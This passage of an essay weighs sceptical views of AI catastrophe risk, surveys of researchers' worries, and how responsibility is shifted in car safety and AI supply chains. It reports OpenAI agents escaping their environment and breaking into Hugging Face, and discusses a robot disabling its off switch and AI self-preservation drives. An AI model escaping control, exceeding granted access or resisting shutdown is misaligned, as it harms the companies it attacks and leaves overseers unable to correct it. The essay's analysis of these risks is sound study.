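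In an online exchange with Russell that year, LeCun replied that only foolish designers would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 for touching the switch would cut the score for disabling it to 0.49, and the robot would leave it alone. But the penalty covers only what the designers thought of. The robot might lock the kitchen door instead, and a more capable system would find more ways around the penalty. LeCun and Russell agree that a badly specified goal is dangerous. They disagree about whether engineers can find and fix the mistakes, as they have with aircraft, before one becomes irreversible.

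LeCun's disagreement is reasoned, though his tone has sometimes been scornful. Part of the argument is weaker now, because the contrast between AI and evolved creatures is less sharp than it was in 2019. Language models learn by imitating text written by people, who do have drives to survive and dominate. In 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development.

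The incident doesn't show that AI systems want power. LeCun could cite it as a case of inadequate safeguards to which the company then responded. It is harder to reconcile with the belief, held by 35% of respondents in Field's survey, that people could always just turn off a misbehaving system, since turning the agents off afterwards could not undo the break-in.

### A distraction from present harms

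In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published a paper on the dangers of large language models, which they called "stochastic parrots" because such models string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Two years later, the signatories of an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. The four researchers published a statement against the letter, arguing that it exaggerated what the products could do and drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission, spreading synthetic text and concentrating power.

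These critics object to the priorities, as Stephen Zoepf did with the trolley problem. They argue that attention is limited and should go to present harms, which are certain, before future ones, which are speculative. They also suspect that talk of catastrophe serves the companies, since a firm that warns its product might end the world is also advertising how powerful that product is.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether one concern crowds out another in survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Headlines about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This weakens the objection as a claim about public opinion, but leaves open whether fears of extinction have diverted research funding and legislators' time, which matter more to the argument.

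Present harms continue, as the wrongful arrests in Florida show. But a break-in by AI agents is itself a present harm, so loss of control is no longer entirely speculative. The two camps also want some of the same things, including outside testing and more disclosure by companies.

### A normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a fuller sceptical case in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them are separate steps. The last is slow because organisations have to change how they work and safety rules limit use where mistakes could do serious harm.

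Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. They argue that a system can do only as much harm as its access allows, and that organisations can restrict that access, monitor the system and build in fail-safes. In their view, a machine that took instructions too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They therefore favour resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from failures, over policies that would confine powerful models to a few companies. They argue that such policies would concentrate power and make a single failure more damaging.

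Slow adoption offers less protection inside a lab, which can use a new model in its own research without waiting for customers or regulators. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Their reasons included competitive advantage and a shortage of computing power. One professor predicted that once people became the bottleneck in AI research, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

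That reply depends on automated research producing rapid gains, which is disputed. Academics in the interviews were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier labs. Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet expect diminishing returns. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent thought there was roughly an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. In a survey of 475 members of AAAI, a professional association for AI researchers, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to achieve AGI, as reported in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

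Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption therefore still holds up fairly well. The OpenAI incident is harder to reconcile with their distinction between capability and power. Restricting access works only while a system cannot break the restrictions, and the agents gained access that Hugging Face had never given them.

### A probability or a worry

Two large surveys seem to disagree about how worried researchers are. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed responses collected in June and July 2024 from 4,260 researchers who had written AI preprints, and found that only 3% named existential risk as their main worry.

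One group in the earlier survey estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version and that their median estimate was 5%. Another group estimated the probability of the same outcome being caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second case is included in the first and so cannot be more likely, which suggests that naming a cause raised the estimates.

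Grace and colleagues report other signs that wording affects forecasts. Asking for the probability of human-level AI by given years produced answers that implied a 50% chance in 34 years, while asking when the chance would reach 50% produced an answer of 17 years. The forecast for automating all occupations was about 70 years later than the one for outperforming people at all tasks, although the two milestones are nearly the same.

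O’Donovan and colleagues instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified safety fears | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

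The widely quoted 3% is a narrow count of the people worried about losing control, since several other categories cover related fears. The last five rows add up to 12%, but that is an upper limit, because one answer could fall into up to three categories and some answers in these rows had little to do with control. For example, one person under "advanced AI" only called AGI "the most interesting one". Even at 12%, most researchers were thinking mainly of something else.

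The results are compatible. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction and is almost certain that criminals will use it for fraud. Grace and colleagues would count this person among those who gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, while O'Donovan and colleagues might well count them under malicious use.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the earlier survey for treating researchers as experts who can predict the future and for leaving no room for other ways of describing the risks. They also note that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team says it valued researchers' answers as evidence of how they currently see the risks, not as forecasts.

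The first criticism has some force. A respondent who has never thought about extinction must still give a number, and 5% or 10% is an easy one to give. People also attach different conditions to their estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three by individual researchers that can't sensibly be averaged: more than 10% within a decade, about 50% with no time limit given, and 70% within three years if governments and companies do nothing to slow down.

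But Grace and colleagues warn against treating the forecasts as a reliable guide to the truth. When asked about other risks, more than half of respondents thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted about AI spreading misinformation, strengthening authoritarian control and worsening inequality.

Respondents to an open question about their main worry can give only one answer, and they tend to name whatever they have come across recently. The word "worry" also combines how likely a harm is, how soon it might come and how bad it would be. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers and policymakers should work on present risks instead of speculating about future ones. A count of main worries cannot support that advice, because it does not show which risks would do the most damage.

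Many researchers seem both hopeful and uneasy about AI. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In 2024, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and classed 41% as seeing both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

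### What the missing answers could change

Most of the people invited to take part in these studies did not.

| Study | Fieldwork | Participants | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 | about 15% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 | about 10% |
| Field and colleagues (interviews) | August–September 2025 | 25 | 14% |

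O’Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire.

A low response rate leaves a lot of room for error, though it does not prove that a result is wrong. The lower figure from the 2023 survey was the 38% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of disaster. The share among all the invited researchers would be about 6% if nobody who ignored the invitation would have said the same, and about 91% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but a large sample does not narrow the range, because it reduces only the error that comes from chance.

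The direction of any bias is hard to guess. A survey about the future of AI may attract people who already think about catastrophe, or sceptics who want to be counted. The 2024 survey came from a centre for responsible innovation, and this may have attracted researchers concerned about AI's social effects. Grace and colleagues compared participation across groups of researchers and found that most responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out bias, because people in the same group can differ in how much they worry.

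### Unfamiliar or unconvinced?

Some safety researchers suspect that their colleagues are unworried because they don't know the arguments. Field's survey measured familiarity with several ideas from the safety literature. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract incorrectly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Respondents who were more familiar with these ideas tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

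Field concludes that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. People who are already worried also have more reason to read the safety literature. Field recruited some respondents through an AI safety fellowship, who probably both knew the terms and were concerned. Including them strengthens the correlation without showing whether familiarity causes concern.

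The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts, but that is equally weak evidence for the reverse argument, that their concern comes from not knowing how the systems work.

Field also tested whether reading about the dangers of technology changes respondents' opinions. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about dangerous technology, including an extract in which Russell explained the alignment problem, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, and five minutes of reading teaches far less than studying a field. The experiment does not rule out an effect of longer study, but it does not support the idea that researchers would worry if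 someone simply explained the problem to them.

Researchers can also accept the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Most of Field's respondents did not know it, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Unfamiliarity probably explains some low concern, particularly among people who know the subject only from films. It doesn't explain LeCun's, since he argued the point with Russell at length.

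### Who has changed their mind

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Bengio redirected much of his research towards safety that year. LeCun still put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, and Ng also remained sceptical.

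Hinton and Bengio had known the arguments for years, but by their own accounts they changed their estimate of how fast the technology was moving. This is consistent with the 13-year drop in the survey forecast between 2022 and 2023. The "too far off" objection had evidently prevented more concern than it appeared to. When it weakened, some people who had accepted it found they had no other objection, although LeCun did.

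The warnings of 2026 are weaker evidence that researchers changed their minds. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but he had already worked on alignment for years. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for tools to slow automated AI development, drew 1,171 signatures from staff at frontier companies, but it does not show what they thought before. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin says that a series of incidents and such warnings brought the risk of self-improving AI to the centre of public debate.

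Researchers' views on slowing down may have shifted as well. In the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, about four in ten rejected developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it, according to Tech Brew (2025). In the AAAI survey, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, The Decoder reported. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

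These results do not establish a trend. The same person could reject the fastest possible pace, oppose a pause on all research and still want the most advanced labs to slow down. Showing that researchers had changed their minds would require asking comparable samples the same question in both years.

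## Shifting responsibility: drivers, users and downstream developers

Tens of thousands of Americans died on the roads every year in the 1950s, so car makers could not dismiss road deaths as a distant worry. But they could still say that preventing them was a job for drivers, the police and road builders.

Often a problem really is someone else's job. Complex products depend on a division of labour, and a tyre company has no duty to check that drivers are sober. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) likewise describes distinct responsibilities for the developers and deployers of AI systems, from collecting data to testing and deployment. To tell a fair division of labour from an evasion, one can ask whether the party given responsibility has the knowledge and power to prevent the harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly proposes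 that regulators allocate responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

Suppose a company trains a program to look for tumours in X-rays, using images from one type of machine, and sells it to hospitals. If the company discloses this and a hospital can test the program on its own machines, the hospital can reasonably take over the checking. But if the company keeps the training data secret, a contract that makes the hospital answerable for every missed tumour gives it a duty to check the program without the information it needs to do so.

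More than one party can pass this test. A driver can brake and a manufacturer can fit better brakes, so showing that the driver could have prevented a death does not clear the manufacturer of responsibility.

### "The nut behind the wheel"

In 1924 and 1926 Herbert Hoover, then US commerce secretary, sponsored national conferences on road safety. The conferences gave rise to a slogan, the "three E's" of enforcement, education and engineering. The lawyer Ralph Nader later wrote that enforcement and education applied to the motorist and engineering to the highway, so none of the three applied to the car.

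The Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024), part of a history of US road safety, describes the organisations that kept this view alive. The National Safety Council, a private body, filled the country with slogans and broadcasts urging people to drive carefully. The President's Committee for Traffic Safety had government offices and civil servants, but groups backed by the car and insurance industries paid most of its director's salary. In 1961 John F. Gordon, the president of General Motors (GM), complained about "amateur engineers" who wanted federal rules on vehicle design. He called it "a perplexing combination of defeatism and wishful thinking" to give up on teaching drivers and try to make collisions harmless. (The agency's account relies heavily on Nader, who had praised researchers at its predecessor, the Bureau of Public Roads, so it is not a neutral source.)

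Some evidence supported the safety experts. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 11.4 in 1940 to 5.2 in 1962. Nader preferred to count deaths per 100,000 people, which fell only from 26.1 in 1940 to 24.9 in 1964. Each mile had become safer, but Americans were driving many more miles. Neither rate shows how much the safe-driving campaigns helped, since roads and medical care were improving too.

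GM also promoted safer highways. Kenneth Stonex, a senior research official there, cleared fixed objects from within 100 feet of the road at the company's proving ground and wanted the same done on public roads. Nader objected that this cost GM very little, because the public would pay for the roads. But highway engineers had the knowledge and power to prevent deaths, and the new expressways had only a fraction of the death rate of ordinary roads. It was fair to ask these engineers to do their share, though this also suited GM.

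Manufacturers blamed their customers as well. Ford advertised safety features in 1956, but Chevrolet outsold it, and the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell". Nader replied that Chevrolet had outsold Ford in other years too, and that Ford's own figures showed buyers liked the safety options.

Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out on 30 November 1965. Its first chapter accused GM of selling a car, the Chevrolet Corvair, that was prone to skid and roll over. Nader argued more broadly that a driver's mistake may cause a crash, but the car's design helps determine whether anyone dies in it. Crash engineering is based on this distinction. He told a Senate subcommittee in February 1966 that a crashworthy car should come first among safety measures because it was "the one that is the most under our control". Getting a design right once is easier than getting millions of drivers to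 behave well every day.

A Bureau of Public Roads analysis supported this. It found that the drivers who had accidents were almost entirely different each year, so taking everyone who had two or more in one year off the road would hardly change the next year's total. Most crashes involved ordinary drivers having a rare lapse. These drivers could be more careful, but they could not redesign a steering column. They also did not know which cars were most dangerous. According to Nader, insurers had data linking vehicle features to injuries and kept it from the public. Blaming drivers for their injuries therefore failed the test, even when it was fair to blame them for the crash.

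### The 1966 law and its heroic version

In March 1966 GM's president apologised to the Senate subcommittee because the company had hired private detectives to investigate Nader. That September President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. The act required the federal government to set safety standards for new vehicles. Manufacturers had to meet them and notify owners of safety defects, so they could no longer answer complaints about design just by calling for better driving.

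Others had pushed for safer cars before Nader's book, although his own account comes close to a story of one young lawyer defeating an industry. In *Unsafe at Any Speed 55th Anniversary Auto Safety Report*, Nader (2021) writes that a handful of bosses in Michigan blocked simple technological "vaccines". But he also credits Liberty Mutual, an insurance company that had fitted a Chevrolet with seat belts, padded panels and other safety features before he wrote his book. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a senator, had blamed the industry in a 1959 article, and the Federal Highway Administration notes that even he was not the first. Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, spent years on a bill to require safety devices in cars bought by the government, and it became law in 1964. The Senate hearings began eight months before Nader's book appeared. A federal study in 1972 found that the early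 Corvair, his leading example, handled no worse than comparable cars.

The historian Peter Norton argues in *Four Paradigms* (2015) that historians often judge one era of traffic safety by the standards of another, and wrongly conclude, for example, that Americans in the 1920s didn't mind road deaths. UNC's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States* summarises the four periods he identifies.

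| Period | Main focus of safety efforts |
|---|---|
| 1900s–1920s | Drivers, whom people blamed for hitting pedestrians |
| 1920s–1960s | Reckless drivers, "jaywalkers" and badly designed roads |
| 1960s–1980s | Vehicle design |
| 1980s onwards | Drivers again, in addition to vehicle design |

When most people walked and a few drove, drivers were the people best able to prevent road deaths, and blaming them protected everyone else. Blaming drivers became an industry excuse only later, once manufacturers knew how to make crashes less deadly.

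The 1966 reforms gave manufacturers a new duty but left drivers' existing duty in place. Johnson signed the Highway Safety Act on the same day as the vehicle act, and it pressed the states to run safety programmes, including driver education. *A Short History of Automotive Safety Program Management, 1900-1970*, a paper from the engineers' society SAE, dates the modern period of safety management from the Highway Safety Act rather than from the vehicle act.

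### The moral crumple zone

Driver assistance reopened the question of who is responsible, because the driver now supervises a machine that does part of the driving. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) borrows a term from car design. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the technology's reputation.

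One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The nose then rose so steeply that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. American news coverage focused on the pilots' errors. But Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, and two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft instead of flying by hand.

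For at least the first minute, the pilots could have saved the plane, so they were not mere scapegoats. But the system had left them badly prepared to do so, and then misled them. Elish does not oppose automation, which she acknowledges has made flying much safer overall. She criticizes engineers and regulators for treating it as superior until something goes wrong, and then expecting a person to take over within seconds, which people do badly.

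She also gives a case where the manufacturer was blamed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave at least six patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The technicians could not have known, and journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine. Elish suggests that the technicians avoided blame partly because the accidents became public slowly, after months of inquiry. Operators are more likely to be blamed straight after a dramatic accident, when they are the most visible people involved.

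In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had misidentified her, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while its software was driving. The safety driver at the wheel was looking down. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have prevented the death by watching the road, and police believed she had been streaming a television programme. Uber could also have prevented it by leaving the Volvo's automatic braking on, and the company was better placed to know that people lose concentration when a machine does the driving. Google had already dropped plans for a car that hands control to the driver in difficult moments, because its engineers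 could not make the handover safe.

### The verdict against Tesla

Tesla calls its driver-assistance system Autopilot. When it released an automatic steering feature in 2015, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said drivers could almost take their hands off the wheel but remained responsible. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), his Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

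In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Tesla had to pay $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

Tesla blamed the driver, McGee. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and he was not looking at the road. The company said car makers do not "insure the world against harm" from reckless drivers, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misrepresented what Autopilot could do, and the trial examined whether the system should have intervened or had made it too easy to stop paying attention.

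The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). That limit would cut Tesla's total bill to about $170 million. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the award or apply a similar limit, arguing that excessive damages discourage useful innovation, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

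The jury's division of fault fits the test well. McGee had the power to prevent the crash and knew he had taken his eyes off the road, so he bore most of the blame. But if a company misleads a driver about his car, he lacks some of the knowledge he needs to supervise it. In a separate lawsuit over a fatal 2023 crash in California, the judge ruled that the name "Autopilot" was itself misleading. Tesla settled that case in September 2026 on confidential terms, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

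One verdict does not show how juries generally see such crashes. Fortune (2025) noted that courts had dismissed many similar cases, or Tesla had settled them, before they reached a jury. Sometimes the driver is to blame. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

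### Before or after my module

Software involves many more people than a driver and a car maker. Since the 1970s programmers have split large systems into modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. This speeds up development, but each developer sees only a small part of the product.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most readily accepted that AI could do harm, but thought dealing with it was a job for whoever came before or after them.

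A university researcher who had invented a general procedure for improving machine learning models saw no way to abuse it beyond the ways people can abuse any machine learning. Another participant compared himself to the maker of a pipe-making machine that a customer had used to make gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun."

An engineer further down the chain had built a translation demo from existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for the open-source framework he had used, because others had built it. He also did not check his translations for bias, because he expected the next engineer to know about bias and thought "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Near the end of the chain, a technical lead built virtual-reality software for defence companies. Program managers dealt with the customers, which let him "turn a blind eye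 to certain social aspects" of the work.

By this test, the university researcher has a good case for shifting responsibility, because almost anyone who applies his procedure will know more about the application than he does. The translation engineer has a weaker case. His client may know that translations can be biased in general, but the engineer knows which models and data he combined, and he could test the output and publish the results. The technical lead had arranged not to know about his company's customers, but the company knew them and chose which ones to accept, so it had both the knowledge and the power.

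Passing a problem to users also fails if nobody tells them about it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains that a company that uses an AI system may not know its risks because suppliers keep them confidential, don't know about them either, or each supply a part that is harmless until someone combines it with the others. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another.

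Widder and Nafus recruited partly through existing contacts, so their interviews show how developers reason but not how common this reasoning is. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) similarly reports, from separate interviews, that developers were committed to preventing harm but left the main responsibility with users. The idea that developers shift responsibility to others is now standard in academic work on AI. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites Widder and Nafus for it, and *No One to Blame* (2026) includes shifting blame to end users in its framework of nine conditions that make AI unaccountable.

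Widder and Nafus suggest three remedies. Developers could keep the modules but attach a record of known flaws that each user adds to. Customers could question suppliers about their data and labour, and put the answers into contracts. Or developers could stop building general modules and work closely with the people who will use the system. This last idea is appealing but slow. One team spent 19 months in weekly meetings with community health workers to build a patient intake form. The remedies assume that engineers can act on what they learn, but many have little power at work.

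### A general tool with a known abuse

The best defence of developers who do not police their users is that a general tool has too many uses for its maker to foresee. Supporters of free software add that trying to control those uses would backfire. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) sets out their case. The Free Software Foundation opposes even a licence that forbids torture, because nobody could enforce it. If all developers banned whatever they found immoral, from warfare to meat production, a program assembled from many people's code would come with conditions that nobody could follow. Users would then turn to proprietary software.

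This argument is persuasive for a programming language or a compression algorithm, but weaker for a tool with one notorious abuse. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed 11 people involved in a project that makes deepfakes, videos in which software replaces one person's face with another's. A 2019 study had found that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without the consent of the people shown. The project's leaders knew of such uses and did not claim otherwise. They publicly condemned them, banned people who asked for help with them, and said they could do nothing more.

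They gave several reasons. Their licence allows anyone to use the code for any purpose, a principle free-software supporters call Freedom 0. They said that any user could delete a filter from open code, and that other programs would do the same job if theirs disappeared because, as one participant put it, "this genie's out of the bottle". Another compared blaming the project for a deepfake to blaming a paint manufacturer for an offensive picture.

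Read literally, the test is one the leaders pass, because a man who makes a pornographic deepfake of a colleague knows what he is doing and can stop. But he is also the person who wants to do it, so leaving prevention to him will not prevent the harm. When the harm is deliberate, anyone applying the test has to consider who else could prevent it, and the women in the videos could not.

The developers had more power than they claimed. The leaders had chosen the licence themselves, although changing it later would have needed the consent of many anonymous contributors. One participant thought that a filter would stop a lot of people, because most people who want to make pornography are not interested in how the software works. If 100 people download the program for that purpose, and ten can remove the filter, 30 find another program and 60 give up, the filter prevents most of the abuse even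 though it is easy to defeat. A team in Widder and Nafus's interviews had acted on this reasoning by removing parts of its toolkit that made it easy to turn face detection, which only finds faces in a picture, into face recognition. Anyone could still build the missing parts, but it took more work.

The project's leaders replied that if they added a filter, somebody would copy the code without it, and users might move to the copy, which would have no moderators and no rules against abuse. This is a serious argument, but it depends on a prediction about users, and the interviews cannot show whether it is right. It is also harder to accept as the whole explanation because the leaders did not always use the power they had. One said that crash reports sometimes revealed pornographic uses of the program. He tried not to read those details and did not ban the users, because the reports helped him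 improve the software.

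## Technical reframing in cars and software: crash safety, hazard ratings and secure code

Builders who accept that they should prevent a harm need something they can design and test for. Engineers cannot measure "cars should not kill people", so someone picks a quantity to stand in for the complaint, such as the force on a driver's chest. Researchers work out how to measure it, a standard sets a limit, and a company or regulator makes a particular person responsible for meeting it. This can save many lives, but it also narrows attention, because nobody has a budget or a deadline for anything the quantity leaves out.

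### Crash injury as a problem of energy

In 1917 Hugh De Haven, a trainee pilot, survived a mid-air collision with severe internal injuries, which he blamed on the buckle of his safety belt. He suspected that survival in such crashes depended on what the body hit, though most people put it down to luck. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. One woman had fallen 144 feet onto a metal ventilator box, which crumpled under her and saved her life.

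If a body moving at speed v stops over a distance d, its average deceleration is v²/2d. Suppose a car hits a wall at 30 mph. If the front crumples by 60 cm and a belt holds the driver in place, the driver slows down at about 15 times the acceleration of gravity (15 g). An unbelted driver keeps moving until he hits the steering column, and if he then stops within 5 cm, he slows down at about 180 g. The car's design determines how abruptly the driver stops, although he loses the same energy in both cases.

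Engineers also needed to know how much force a human body could withstand. John Paul Stapp, a US Air Force doctor, tested this on himself. In December 1954 he rode a rocket sled to 632 mph and stopped in 1.4 seconds, with a peak deceleration of about 46 g. The ride burst blood vessels in his eyes, but he recovered. Stapp then turned to cars, and in 1955 he started a conference on crash research that still meets.

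William Haddon, a doctor and public health researcher, treated injury like a disease, with energy as its cause. He divided a crash into the periods before, during and after the impact, and asked what people, vehicles and surroundings contributed in each. For example, a padded dashboard helps during the impact and a fast ambulance helps afterwards. Haddon became the first head of the federal agency that enforced the 1966 vehicle safety act, which gave him legal power to apply this approach. Under one early standard, a steering assembly could exert no more than 2,500 pounds of force on a chest-shaped block that struck it at 15 mph.

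The steering standard is a prime example of technical reframing because engineers could meet it without deciding who was at fault in a crash, and the improved steering column protected careless drivers as well as careful ones. The US road safety regulator estimates that vehicle safety technology saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, over half of them through seat belts.

For decades, the main dummy used in crash tests represented an average-sized man. In a 2011 study, Dipan Bose and colleagues found that belted women had 47% higher odds of severe injury than belted men in comparable crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety later attributed much of the gap to differences in the cars women drive and the crashes they have, so the dummy is probably only part of the explanation. A dummy in the driver's seat also does not measure injuries to pedestrians hit by the car,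 and American regulators did not propose a standard for pedestrian impacts until 2024.

### How engineers rate a hazard

Cars now contain many electronics that can fail in ways a crash test won't reveal. ISO 26262, an international standard first published in 2011, helps engineers decide how much effort to put into each possible failure. They imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate it on three scales.

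| Scale | What engineers estimate | Top rating |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (S0–S3) | How badly the malfunction could hurt someone | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure (E0–E4) | How often a car is in that situation | E4: more than 10% of operating time |
| Controllability (C0–C3) | Whether people could avoid the harm | C3: fewer than 90% of drivers could |

The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D. The standard sets out the combinations in a table, but adding up the three numbers gives the same level, provided none of them is zero. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, the company's ordinary quality control is enough.

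Suppose an electric steering motor turns the wheels sharply on a motorway without a command. This could be fatal (S3), cars spend a lot of time on motorways (E4), and few drivers could react in time (C3). The ratings total 10, which is level D. If the motor instead stops helping, the steering becomes heavy, but almost any driver can keep the car in its lane (C1). The severity and exposure ratings are the same, but the total falls to 8, which is level B.

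The level affects what the company must do. The target for level D is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation, ten times stricter than for level B. People independent of the project must review the safety work, and the project must have a safety manager.

This method helps engineers see exactly where they disagree. If a colleague thinks 95% of drivers could correct the sudden turn, the rating drops to C2 and the hazard to level C. The team can then test drivers in a simulator and count how many correct it. A controllability rating depends on how motorists actually behave, whereas Hoover's safety experts asked how they ought to behave. Engineers may still be tempted to use the rating to shift responsibility to drivers, since assuming an alert driver makes a design cheaper.

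Exposure ratings can also hide who is at risk. A fault that matters only on icy mountain roads gets a low exposure rating because most cars rarely drive on them, but people who live there face the danger all winter. ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions. The Uber car that killed a woman in Tempe misidentified her, which can happen even when every part is working. A companion standard, ISO 21448, now covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, though it does not tell a company whether to offer the system at all.

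### What the Pinto memo calculated

The Ford Pinto, a small car that went on sale in 1970, had its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear-end crash could puncture it. The magazine Mother Jones (1977) published figures from an internal Ford memo on deaths from fuel leaks and fires.

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
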